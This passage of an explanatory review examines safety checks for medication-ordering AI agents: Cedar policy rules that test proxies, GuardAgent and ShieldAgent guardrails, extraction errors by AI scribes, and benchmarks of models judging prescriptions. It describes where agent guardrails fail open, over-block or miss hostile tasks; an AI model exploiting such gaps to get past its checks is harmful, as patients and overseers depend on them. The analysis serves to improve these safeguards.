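The Cedar allergy rule is a proxy rule, meaning a hard rule that tests a sign of safety instead of the hazard. It checks whether somebody mentioned allergies, not whether the drug conflicts with the patient's allergy.

A simple way to recognise a proxy rule is to change the hazard and see whether the verdict changes. If Joan's allergy were to latex instead of penicillin, the pseudocode check would pass her amoxicillin. The Cedar rule would return the same verdict as before, because it has no access to the allergy list.

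A proxy rule can have every other quality people want from a hard rule. This one is consistent, and it blocks the order if the flag is missing. Cedar is also formally verified, meaning mathematical proofs support the way it evaluates rules. Those proofs cover how Cedar evaluates the flag, but they can't establish that amoxicillin is safe for Joan when the flag is true.

The problem was already in the requirement before it was translated, because the requirement specified a confirmation rather than a comparison. The program in step 2 had no error to find, and the rule matched the requirement that the model in step 3 compared it with. Hong and colleagues' tools have the same weakness. According to Mondl and colleagues, these tools prompt the user to reply CONFIRM after reviewing the patient's allergies. A hospital that wants medications compared with allergies therefore has to say so in its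 policy, in words such as "compare each ingredient with each recorded allergy".

Cedar's limits don't explain the proxy either. Another rule in the same set prevents the agent from switching patients mid-session. An ordinary program compares the patient in the current call with the patient from earlier in the session and stores the result as true or false, and Cedar tests that value. The pseudocode check could work the same way: it would store its verdict, and Cedar would forbid the order unless the verdict was PASS.

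Other rules in the set are also proxies. One permits access to patient data only if the stated purpose is "patient care", but the agent fills in that field itself. Another requires the agent to retrieve the patient's record before writing to it. This stands in for testing whether the patient exists, because a check run on a recording can't query the live database.

Sometimes a proxy is the best available test. No database records whether Joan wants this order sent now, so it is reasonable to ask her to confirm it. For a drug allergy, the software can look up both the drug and the recorded allergy, so it does not need a proxy.

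The rules also differ in what happens when a fact is missing. Mondl and colleagues describe their system as failing closed because an error in the policy engine blocks the action. But a default rule permits anything that no other rule forbids. When session data is missing, the allergy rule forbids the order, but the rule against switching patients does not block the call because it needs a stored mismatch to fire. A separate rule that requires confirmation would still stop the agent from writing to the wrong patient's record, but not from reading it.

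### Why the rules blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs

Mondl and colleagues' main result comes from the runs in which Hong and colleagues' guardrail was already on. In 86 of the 300 ordinary runs, the agent tried to write something to the record, such as a medication order or a blood pressure reading. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of those 86. They also blocked all 32 of the hostile-task runs in which the agent tried to write, so they barely distinguished ordinary work from attempts at manipulation.

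The paper interprets this as a sign of wider coverage. Hong and colleagues enforced 23 requirements. The Cedar rules cover more of the same policy, so they find violations that the first guardrail missed. This explanation is partly right, because an agent can break a policy during an ordinary task. But the published counts of how often each rule fired point to two other causes. The counts pool all the recorded runs, so they can't show what caused each of the 85.

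The first cause is the use of recordings, in which the agent can't respond to a block. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both test whether the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it in the latest message. In a live run, a block might prompt the agent to ask, "Is this for Joan, born in 1961?", and the order could go ahead once the user said yes. Some of the 85 runs might therefore have finished normally after one more question.

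The second cause is over-blocking. Suppose the agent orders nitrofurantoin for Joan but leaves out the dose, and the tool returns an error. The agent adds the dose and tries again. One Cedar rule, which fired 346 times, blocks the new call because the previous call failed, with no exception for corrected calls. Another, which fired 173 times, blocks it because the drug matches the one in the failed order. Both rules forbid the kind of corrected retry that Hong and colleagues credit for the higher task success.

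Orders for tests and referrals have a similar problem. One rule rejects any such order with a stated priority other than "stat", the medical term for immediate. This rule comes from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools, not from the written policy, and it fired 280 times. Another rule forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. An agent ordering a routine blood test breaks the first rule if it marks the test as routine and the second if it marks it as "stat", so it can satisfy both only by leaving the priority out.

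Nobody labelled the 86 runs as safe or hazardous, so the false-positive rate is unknown. If most of the attempted writes were acceptable, the rules would stop nearly all of the agent's useful work except looking things up. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules enforced, not task success, but they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off. A live test that reported both task success and the rules' verdicts on labelled cases would show whether the rules block mostly hazardous writes or mostly acceptable ones.

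### Code written for each request

Both teams set their rules before the agent started work. In *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the checking code during the run. The developer supplies the safety rules in ordinary language. For each request, the model reads those rules and a log of the agent's proposed actions, and retrieves similar past cases as examples. It then plans the check, turns the plan into code and runs it. If the code crashes, the model can debug it up to three times. The result of the check determines whether the agent's action goes ahead.

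This approach would let a hospital add a rule by writing a sentence. It also reaches its verdict by running code, which helps with exact comparisons. In one example, a nurse's question needed two databases, but nurses had permission for only one. A model that judged the request directly added the forbidden database to the nurse's permissions and allowed access. The code compared the databases needed with those permitted and refused access.

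Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent with four language models on two sets of cases. In the first, staff in different roles asked for data from a hospital's intensive-care records. GuardAgent caught 96.9% to 98.1% of the forbidden requests, depending on the model, and refused none of the permitted ones. The second set applied six rules to web tasks, such as a ban on hotel bookings by users under 18. GuardAgent caught 69% to 94% of the forbidden actions in this set, and with Llama 3.1 it also refused about 14 of the 100 permitted ones. Neither set included a test of whether a drug was safe for a patient.

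GPT-4's web failures mostly involved one broad rule about films, music and videos. The model did not recognize that the rule covered more specific requests. It could make the same mistake with a medication policy, because it will apply a rule against penicillins to an order for Augmentin only if it recognizes that Augmentin contains a penicillin.

The paper also compares GuardAgent with what it calls "hardcoded safety rules", which performed much worse. Those rules were text added to the agent's instructions, not program code, so the comparison doesn't show that code written during the run is better than code written in advance.

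Hong and colleagues classify GuardAgent as a guardrail that can't give guarantees. Its model may write different code for each request, so a pharmacist can't review the code in advance. Writing the rules beforehand doesn't provide a guarantee either if a model still chooses among them. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen et al. (2025) extract rules from policy documents in advance, and a language model retrieves the relevant ones for each action. The system caught 90.1% of violations on their own test set of web tasks.

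In its developers' tests, GuardAgent was more accurate when it had existing code to work from. The developers gave it two ready-made functions, one of which compares a user's permissions with the databases a request needs. When they removed the relevant functions and the example code, accuracy with GPT-4 on the hospital cases fell from 98.7% to 90.8%, mainly because more of the code failed to run.

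Every medication order has the same few fields, so a model has little reason to rewrite the comparison for each one. A fixed function like the pseudocode can do the comparison, and a pharmacist can review its tables before any patient depends on them. The model may still have to work out which drug Joan means or what "PCN" stands for, and if it makes a mistake, the function receives the wrong facts.

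## How language models supply the facts that rules test

The third premise in the argument for checking first is that the rule receives true and complete facts. The allergy check in the previous section needs a drug and an allergy list, and both usually begin as speech or typed text. A language model often has to turn these into entries that code can compare. If it gets an entry wrong, the rule still runs without an error and returns a verdict based on the wrong facts.

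Suppose Joan moves to a new clinic that doesn't have her old record. The agent asks about allergies, and she answers, "I came out in hives with penicillin when I was six. My sister's the one who can't take sulfa drugs. I'm fine with aspirin, I have one every day." The model should record a penicillin allergy and a daily aspirin, and leave out her sister's allergy.

| Step | Silent failure | Consequence |
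|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The model leaves out the penicillin allergy | Amoxicillin can pass |
| Negation | "I'm fine with aspirin" becomes an aspirin allergy | Joan's list shows a false allergy, and her daily aspirin may go unrecorded |
| Family history | The sister's sulfa allergy goes on Joan's list | The check blocks sulfa drugs because of an allergy Joan doesn't have |
| Coding | "Penicilin" matches no drug code, and the software discards it | Amoxicillin can pass |
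| Patient identity | Joan's allergy goes into another patient's record | Amoxicillin can pass for Joan, and the check blocks it for the other patient |

One error can also hide another. If the model's only error is leaving out the penicillin allergy, Joan's list is empty and the check returns UNKNOWN. If it also adds the sister's sulfa allergy, the list has one entry, which resolves and doesn't match amoxicillin, so the check returns PASS.

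### What AI scribes leave out and make up

Commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a consultation, already do the first part of this job. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three of them. The consultations were UK recordings with actors as patients, US clinic visits and scenarios the researchers wrote. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one suspected error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

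The largest group of errors involved allergies and medication lists, with about 47 distinct errors across 33 consultations. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

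The scribes also swapped drug names. Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and the skin cream Cetraben became the antihistamine cetirizine. Rules handle these swaps worse than misspellings because cetirizine, for example, is a real drug with a valid code, so the lookup succeeds.

The scribes also made mistakes with negation and family history. One note recorded that a patient had denied swelling and redness, although the patient had reported inflamed knees. Another recorded the grandmother's cancer as the mother's. In a third case, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. A scribe could make the same mistake if Joan corrected herself about a drug name. These errors came from only a few consultations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

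In a sample of the notes, the share with a verified error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly the reviewers judged. Two clinicians checked 33 of the verified errors between them and upheld 32, so most of the errors Fox and colleagues counted are real. The scribes had no patient record to work from, but an agent with Joan's old record could compare her answer with it, and a developer could program the agent to ask her about any difference.

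### When a term matches nothing

After the model picks out "penicillin" or "PCN", the software has to find the matching code in a drug database. *From Conversation to Query Execution*, a set of tests for agents that search health records, lists the mismatch between users' terms and database entries as one of two core obstacles.

Patients' own wording makes the job harder, at least for small models. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 66.8% on the baseline wording to 52.4% when patients described the same illness in their own way. Having the model first rewrite the patient's account as a list of clinical facts cut the gap from about 14 points to 5. One instruction was to record "breath-guard", one patient's name for an inhaler, as "inhaler".

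The same instructions required the model to return an empty list when information was missing, so an empty allergy list could again mean either no allergies or no information about them.

Abbreviations are another source of error. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found that the model had made something up in 3.4% of encounters, most often by expanding an acronym or naming a drug incorrectly. "PCN" in Joan's old record can also stand for percutaneous nephrostomy, a tube that drains a kidney. If the model used that meaning, it would record her allergy as a procedure, and a search for allergies would not find it.

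Suppose Joan types "penicilin" and the lookup finds no exact match. The developer has three options:

- **Return "not found".** The pseudocode check does this, so it can't return PASS.
- **Take the closest match.** This fixes most typing errors, but the closest match can be a different drug. Penicillamine, an arthritis drug, differs from penicillin by only a few letters.
- **Keep only the terms that matched.** The unmatched allergy disappears, and the rule can't distinguish Joan from a patient who never had it.

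The third option, skipping a term that has no code, is the most dangerous because it leaves no trace. It's also easy to write by accident, since a program that collects the codes it finds will leave out any term without one. The safest design keeps the patient's original words next to any code, so a pharmacist can see that "penicilin" was entered but matched nothing.

### Fixed goals and free wording in emergency contraception

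A Finnish prototype illustrates why this step needs a language model and how the model can lose a fact. In *Medication counseling with large language models*, Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to advise pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. Customers in Finland can buy these pills without a prescription, but the law requires extra counselling. The researchers divided the counselling into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as finding out how long ago the customer had sex and checking for contraindications.

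The first version of the system followed a script in which each answer led to a predefined next step. This was too rigid because no script can list every way to describe a condition. For example, the system's table of contraindications includes "Severe Malabsorption Disorder (e.g., Crohn's)" and "Asthma (if glucocorticoids)", but a customer is more likely to mention coeliac disease, or to say she has asthma without adding that her medicine contains a glucocorticoid, a type of steroid.

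The redesigned system keeps the goals fixed and uses language models for the wording. A file specifies each step's goal, its risk on a scale from 1 to 5, how to confirm that it succeeded and what comes next. Three agents share the work:

1. The Conversationalist talks to the customer and follows the file.
2. The Symptom assessor translates the customer's words into the table's terms. A matching tool finds similar terms, with a default threshold of 0.6. A separate call to a model tests whether a condition belongs to a listed category, so "Celiac disease" becomes "Severe Malabsorption Disorder". If it doesn't belong, the call returns "None".
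3. The Medicine interpreter matches the terms again at a stricter threshold of 0.8, which still accepts "astma" for asthma. It then looks up which pills are safe.

The matching tools replaced an earlier design in which the model chose the terms itself. When a customer's word resembled several entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model sometimes took the first, sometimes none, and sometimes passed on the customer's original word. The tools now return all the close matches, and the agent is supposed to ask the customer which one she means.

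The second match is stricter than the first, so it can correct a misspelling but can't recover a condition that the Symptom assessor has dropped as irrelevant. Also, "None" can mean either that the condition is harmless or that the model didn't recognise it. A safety check needs separate answers for these two cases, and an unrecognised condition should lead to a question or a handoff.

Sabel and colleagues describe problems they saw during development but don't report error rates. For example, the model could skip a step when the conversation departed from the file. If it skips the contraindication step, the later steps have nothing to check. The researchers recommend starting with a human in the loop and reducing supervision only as the system proves reliable.

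### Rules that check the model's output in Amazon's MEDIC

An older system has measured results, but for dosing directions rather than allergies. Doctors often send directions that a patient could misread, and pharmacy staff rewrite them. For example, "500 mg before procedure" becomes "take one tablet by mouth before procedure". Mistakes can be fatal; methotrexate, for instance, can kill a patient who takes a weekly dose every day.

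*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests rewritten medication directions. Rules first standardise the doctor's text. A small language model, trained on 1,000 expert-labelled directions and synthetic variations of them, then extracts parts such as the dose, route and frequency. More rules assemble these parts into a sentence, but they stop if, for example, the frequency is missing, a part has two different values, or the result conflicts with a drug database.

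The researchers compared MEDIC with two plain language models on 1,200 prescriptions. They counted suggestions with errors that could have reached the pharmacist's check.

| System | Errors relative to MEDIC, all prescriptions | Errors relative to MEDIC, only where MEDIC gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 1 | 1 |
| T5, trained on 1.5 million directions | 1.51 | 0.58 |
| Claude, given ten examples | 4.38 | not given here |

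MEDIC gave an answer for about 80% of the prescriptions, and on those the T5 model made fewer errors than MEDIC did. MEDIC did better overall because its rules stopped it on the hard cases, which a person then had to handle, while T5 went on writing directions with misleadingly high confidence.

Waikar (2025), in *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk*, also reports that standard language models made more errors than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used. When Amazon Pharmacy ran MEDIC in its live system, errors that pharmacists caught before they reached the patient fell by 33%. These comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the ratio for Claude doesn't describe current models. Amazon staff were still presenting MEDIC in July 2025, when Chen and Pais described it alongside a customer-service assistant in *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy*.

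A medication agent could use the same design for allergies. Code could reject an allergen that isn't in the drug database, or one without a matching quotation from the patient. But these rules catch only facts that are inconsistent or unsupported. A database can show that a drug doesn't come as a tablet, but not whether Joan is allergic to penicillin.

### Allergies that appear only in notes

*Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* points out that allergy information also appears in the patient's lab results, nursing charts and free-text notes, which don't connect to the allergy section of the record. This gap can cause both kinds of error, because a rule that reads only the allergy list will miss a reaction that a nurse described in a note, as well as a note that Joan took amoxicillin without trouble.

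The number of allergies recorded only in free text is hard to estimate. *Documentation of Drug and Non‐Drug Allergies in Public Hospital Electronic Health Records*, a 2025 survey of UK allergy specialists, provides some evidence. Of 103 clinicians, 45% entered non-drug allergies in the electronic record only sometimes, rarely or never, and 39% had trouble finding suitable codes. Respondents also described using free text instead. Only about one in ten members of the specialists' society replied, and they may be the ones with the strongest complaints. Non-drug allergies matter for medicines because tablets contain ingredients besides the drug, such as the lactose and starch in the contraceptive pills.

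Coded entries can also lack detail. In *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, a study of 223 patients, the hospital system listed the severity of the reaction as unknown in 91% of cases. Four patients were known to have taken the suspect drug again, and one went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

A language model can recover some allergy information from clinical notes. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. The summaries come from MIMIC, a research database whose ready-made tables have no full allergy list. For the allergy section, the software tried fixed rules first and used a language model only when the result failed a validation test. Doctors checked a sample of the model's output against the notes and judged 99.8% of the allergy entries and 95.2%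 of the past medical history entries correct.

That is very accurate, but a discharge summary has a labelled allergy section, which makes allergies easier to find than a reaction described halfway through a nurse's note. The doctors also didn't review the entries extracted by the fixed rules, because the researchers considered those rules predictable and easy to audit, though a predictable rule can still make the same mistake every time. The allergy table stores only the name of the allergen, so "PCN: hives, age 6" would lose the hives and the age.

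*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* warns that models are especially likely to invent content when the record is sparse. It recommends that any model-written summary link back to the source, and that a clinician approve the summary before it changes an allergy entry. Approval matters most for deletions. If the model wrongly adds an allergy, the patient may have to wait for another antibiotic, but if it wrongly removes one, the rule can't detect the conflict when that drug is prescribed.

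### Facts that stay hidden until the agent asks

Nobody had written Joan's aspirin in her old record. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeriMedBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents find such facts. Each of its 76 cases describes an older patient and some possible medicines, but hides safety facts that could change the decision. The agent can ask up to three questions, and each answer reveals only what the question covers. The agent must then state what to recommend, what to avoid, which cautions apply and what the alternatives are, and it fails the case if any part is wrong or missing.

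In one case, a 79-year-old needs pain relief, and the options include aspirin and acetaminophen (paracetamol). Asking about kidney function reveals one reason to avoid aspirin, and asking about stomach problems reveals another, while a question about heart failure adds nothing new. An agent that asked neither of the first two questions would lack the main reasons to choose acetaminophen.

Seven language models got between 0% and 7.9% of the cases fully right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, and GPT-5 got 2.6%. Most of the failures did not involve unsafe recommendations. According to the automatic scoring, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no unsafe recommendations but failed on other parts of the decision, such as by omitting a caution. A smaller DeepSeek model had the highest unsafe rate, at 13.2%.

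ATLAS, the researchers' own system, got 23.7% of the cases fully right. It treats every unreported fact as unknown and asks first about the one with the most serious risk. When in use, it relies on fixed rules and a map of clinical guidelines and doesn't call an external language model. ATLAS scored 73.9% on uncovering hidden safety information but only 44.2% on correctly changing its decision in response, so asking the right question was only part of the difficulty. The paper reports the uncovering score only for ATLAS, so it doesn't show how often the other models failed to ask.

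On a different set of 201 cases with complete patient profiles, ATLAS got 92% fully right and Gemini got 38%. Hidden facts probably explain some of the difference between results on the two sets, but the sets also follow different guidelines. The automatic scoring may also be lenient, since it detected no unsafe recommendations from ATLAS on either set, while clinicians who reviewed 40 cases sampled across both sets flagged one.

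*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence justified.

A medication service's code can require a dated answer to "Are you allergic to any medicines?" and "What do you take that you buy without a prescription?" before it accepts an order. This guarantees that the agent asks about allergies, though the model may still overlook the answer. The model can use its judgement to ask about risks that depend on the case, such as kidney function before ordering a painkiller.

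### The right fact in the wrong patient's record

An agent can hear and code a fact correctly and still attach it to the wrong person. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, a 2025 study by Klang and colleagues, tested whether models detect records that don't belong together. The agents received batches of ten emergency-department records from one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes into that patient's chart, with the option of writing "UNKNOWN" if unsure.

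The researchers then altered one record in a batch by replacing its whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the record number, or changing the patient's age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total and copied most of the altered records without comment. GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never flagged the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers and less than 1% of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out a response in 12.6% of cases.

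Newer models may make fewer mistakes with patient record numbers, but ordinary code can catch even a single changed digit by comparing the numbers, much as the program behind the Cedar rule against switching patients does. The code should take the patient's number from the login session, not from the model's output, and compare it with the number on every record the agent reads and every order it sends.

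The comparison can't detect a fact that is entered with the right number but is about someone else. If Joan's daughter uses her mother's login and types "I'm allergic to codeine", every number matches, but the daughter's allergy goes on Joan's list. The agent can reduce that risk by asking who is typing and who the medicine is for before it records anything.

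## Language models as the safety checker

In the design described so far, a language model supplies facts and code decides whether the order is safe. A developer can instead have a model read the patient's record and the proposed order and make that decision.

Joan's record shows why a language model is attractive as a safety checker. A rule that blocks penicillins treats her hives at age six the same as a collapse last year, while a model can weigh how severe the reaction was and how long ago it happened. It can also use a nurse's note that Joan later took amoxicillin without trouble. It can judge whether a dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys, and work out that "my blood thinner" means warfarin even if that phrase isn't in a table.

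In exchange, the developer gives up a fixed procedure. The same order can get a different verdict on a second run.

### Sensitivity without judgement

*MedGuardBench* tests models on both hazardous and safe prescriptions. Each of its 5,001 cases pairs a proposed prescription with a patient profile of 20 fields, such as drug allergies, kidney function and current medicines. The model has to call the prescription safe or unsafe and name which of 17 kinds of risk apply, from allergies to caffeine. In one case, which resembles Joan's, a 72-year-old man on warfarin also takes aspirin every day.

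Claude wrote the cases from reference pages on 87 common drugs. About half of the safe cases look risky at first, for instance because the patient has an allergy that doesn't matter for the drug being checked. Five medical students reviewed 507 of the cases and agreed closely on the verdicts, but nobody checked the rest by hand.

The researchers tested 13 open models on 729 cases, 379 of them unsafe. The models have between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size, and most have fewer than 15 billion. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the best commercial models would perform.

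Two generations of Meta's Llama Guard, which screens chatbot conversations for harmful content, failed in opposite ways. Llama-Guard-7B caught one in 379 unsafe prescriptions (0.3%) and flagged none of the safe ones, perhaps because an order for warfarin contains no offensive language. Llama-Guard-2-8B caught 97.4% of the unsafe prescriptions, the highest sensitivity of any untrained model in the study, but it also flagged 80.3% of the safe ones, so a clinic could not use it. Neither model correctly named any of the risks.

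General-purpose models did better, but none combined high sensitivity with few false alarms. Qwen3-14B caught 83% of the unsafe prescriptions and flagged 15% of the safe ones. Even the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged 33% of the safe prescriptions while catching 88% of the unsafe ones.

### Removing and swapping the patient's profile

A proxy rule gives the same result regardless of the patient's allergies. The researchers tested four of the models for a similar weakness by changing the patient's profile while keeping the prescription the same.

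The untrained models probably did use facts about the patient, but took many of them from a short description of the case. When the researchers left the patient's profile blank, the models' accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, and two of the four became slightly more accurate. The paper concludes that untrained models make little use of the patient's details. But the prompt with the blank profile seems to have kept the case description. In the warfarin example, that description mentions both warfarin and aspirin, so the model would not need the profile to find the hazard. When the researchers removed the description as well, sensitivity fell by 10 to 25 points.

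Giving the models another patient's profile had a larger effect, lowering agreement with the original verdicts by 5 to 21 points. The profile's content therefore did influence the untrained models, but the swap can't show whether it influenced them correctly, because the researchers kept the original patient's answers. A drug that is unsafe for someone with failing kidneys may be fine for the patient whose profile was swapped in.

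A cleaner test changes one fact about the patient and updates the correct answer to match. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to build pairs of cases that differ like this. The method starts from safety rules that people have checked against their sources, then changes only the patient information that determines whether a rule applies. For example, replacing Joan's penicillin allergy with a latex allergy, as in the test for proxy rules, would create a pair of cases for her amoxicillin order. A model that calls both orders unsafe would score 50% on the pair without showing that it can tell them apart.

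### Training a model to check the patient's details

The *MedGuardBench* team then trained 12 of the models to tie each verdict to the patient's details, using three methods:

- **Distillation.** A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote an explanation for each training case. It went through all 17 risks and named the patient detail behind each one that applied. The smaller model learned to produce similar explanations.
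- **A self-written check.** After distillation, a further round taught the model to write down the relevant facts about the drug, how the patient's details affect them, and the evidence for each risk before flagging it. The paper calls this Context Unrolling.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This also started from the distilled model. The model produced eight answers to each case, and a formula scored them. Correct verdicts and correctly named risks earned points, and missing an unsafe case carried the largest penalty.

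The researchers did not combine the self-written check with reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe prescriptions caught, then the share of safe ones wrongly flagged.

| Model | Untrained | Distillation | Self-written check | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-7B | 0.3% / 0% | 89.4% / 6.9% | 95.8% / 14.3% | 92.6% / 7.4% |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | 97.4% / 80.3% | 96.3% / 17.4% | 95.8% / 8.9% | 97.6% / 13.1% |
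| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% / 10.0% | 98.4% / 24.6% | 97.1% / 17.1% | 95.5% / 12.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% / 15.0% | 96.6% / 13.4% | 96.0% / 7.2% | 97.6% / 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 89.1% / 56.4% | 95.3% / 15.4% | 96.6% / 16.9% | 98.4% / 40.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 92.3% / 38.6% | 97.9% / 26.0% | 97.4% / 17.4% | 98.2% / 16.3% |

Distillation made Qwen3-4B much more sensitive but more than doubled its false alarms. The trained model tended to treat any chronic illness or long medication list as a hazard. Training models to write the safety check themselves reduced this problem in most models. In Qwen3-4B, it lowered false alarms to 17.1%, compared with 26.3% after another round of the original training and 24.9% when the checking steps were put in the prompt.

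Reinforcement learning was less predictable. It nearly halved Qwen3-4B's false alarm rate compared with distillation but raised ShieldGemma-2B's from 15% to 40%. Developers would have to test it on their specific model.

Removing the patient profile from the trained models mostly increased false alarms. For Qwen3-8B with the self-written check, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.7% to 29.8%, while sensitivity stayed above 97%. After training, the patient's details mainly helped the models identify safe prescriptions.

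Allergies remained one of the hardest risks to name. The paper scores each risk with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100. The trained models scored between 43 and 69 on allergies and adverse reactions, compared with 87 to 98 on pregnancy and breastfeeding. A model can call a prescription unsafe without naming the right risk, so these scores don't give the rate of missed allergies. They do suggest that models have trouble connecting an allergy to a related drug. The profile states pregnancy directly, while a penicillin allergy matters for a cephalosporin only through a link between the two drugs. The pseudocode check looks up this link in a table. Reinforcement learning improved the allergy score in every model, by as much as 25 points.

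Even with the best results, many blocks would be wrong if, as in the earlier example, only 50 of 1,000 orders were hazardous. Qwen3-14B with the self-written check would correctly block 48 orders and wrongly block about 68, so roughly two in five blocks would be right.

### False alarms on real patients

The trained models did far worse on real patients. The researchers assembled 1,618 records from US reports of drug side effects, a national health survey and a hospital database, and used fixed rules to label each prescription safe or unsafe. The trained models wrongly flagged 71% to 98% of the safe cases, depending on the model and the source of the records, while untrained Qwen3-4B wrongly flagged 38% to 59%.

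Distillation raised the share of unsafe patients for whom Qwen3-4B named the right hazard from 4% to 90%. But the distilled model also listed an average of 2.7 risks per patient, most of which did not match the labels.

The researchers suggest that the invented profiles were too simple, so the models learned to treat detail as a sign of danger. They also regard the false-alarm rates as upper limits, because the rules used to label patients could have missed real hazards. Even so, a developer can't assume a 7% false-alarm rate on written cases will hold in a clinic.

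A larger model did better on National Health Service (NHS) records in England. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by having it review the medicines of 277 patients. An experienced clinician judged the results. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem that needed action. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no such problem, a false-positive rate of 16.9%.

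The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate, because the clinician read the model's output while reviewing each case and may have leaned towards agreeing with it. The model's verdicts also varied between runs, so the same order could pass one check and fail the next with no change in the patient's record. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, it repeated an initial flag 96% of the time but an initial clearance only 63% of the time.

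### Finding a problem and choosing what to do

The model correctly identified every issue in 121 of the 206 patients with a problem. For 71 of the 206, or about a third, it also proposed a fully appropriate response. Counting the 59 patients it correctly left alone, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

Lack of medical knowledge explained only a small part of the failures. Of the 178 failures Normand and colleagues found, 25 were factual errors. For example, the model wrongly said in separate cases that the heart medicine Monomil XL contained the blood thinner clopidogrel, was a calcium channel blocker, and was an opioid. A drug database would prevent this kind of error.

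In the other 153 failures, the model applied knowledge badly to the patient's situation. One woman's doctor had prescribed 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, to reach 3.75 mg, a dose no single tablet provides. The model called this a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. In another case, the model correctly identified a dangerous combination of methotrexate and a painkiller, but recommended withholding the methotrexate without consulting the specialist who managed it, which could have caused the patient's disease to flare up.

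These failures matter for the fourth premise in the argument for checking first, that what follows a block is safe. A checker that only returns BLOCK can be useful even if it would propose a poor remedy. But if the agent carries out a poor remedy, a correct warning can lead to a new hazard. The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without review. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart drug immediately without finding out why the patient took it, could have caused severe harm.

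In this study, the model had only coded records, without doctors' notes, and could not look anything up or ask questions. The prompt also required it to recommend specific actions, which may have encouraged overconfidence. An agent that can request missing information might avoid some of these errors, and newer models may avoid more.

### An allergy in the record but not in the answer

Models also overlook facts in the prompt. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 questions built from the records of 584 hospital patients. Each question gives the patient's history up to a certain moment and asks which of about seven drugs, with doses, are appropriate. The correct answers are the drugs clinicians ordered.

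A language model created tempting wrong answers by writing out the reasoning behind a correct drug and then altering or ignoring one step. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, ignoring the allergy makes amoxicillin-clavulanate (Joan's Augmentin) a natural choice. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 97% clearly inappropriate. GPT-5 did best, choosing exactly the right set of drugs in 48.7% of questions.

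The paper reports the number of allergy errors for only two models. Gemini 3 Flash chose a drug listed in the patient's allergies in 70 questions (4.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 67 (4.3%). Many questions probably didn't offer such a drug, so the error rate among those that did must be higher. Stronger models make the error too. In one example, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a type of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy.

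Chen and colleagues then reran those 137 questions with the allergy list repeated at the end of the prompt. In 117 of them (85%), the model no longer chose any drug the patient was allergic to.

The repeated list contained nothing new, so a model that didn't know amoxicillin is a penicillin would not have learned it from the list. In most of the 117 cases, therefore, the model already had the knowledge but had failed to use a fact from earlier in a long prompt. The median prompt was about 3,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and some exceeded 100,000.

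The reminder may also have worked as a hint that allergies mattered for this question. The researchers reran only the questions with allergy errors, so they could not tell whether the reminder would make models reject safe drugs elsewhere. The 20 remaining errors might have occurred because the model lacked the knowledge, or because it also failed to use the reminder.

The finding supports fetching the allergy list and putting it next to the request before an agent plans. One reminder at the start may not be enough, because every tool result adds text after it, so the software should insert the list again just before the model drafts an order. If the reminder worked as well on new cases, Gemini 3 Flash would still choose a listed allergen in about 0.7% of questions. A rule at the tool call can stop orders for listed allergens, and the reminder reduces how many reach it.

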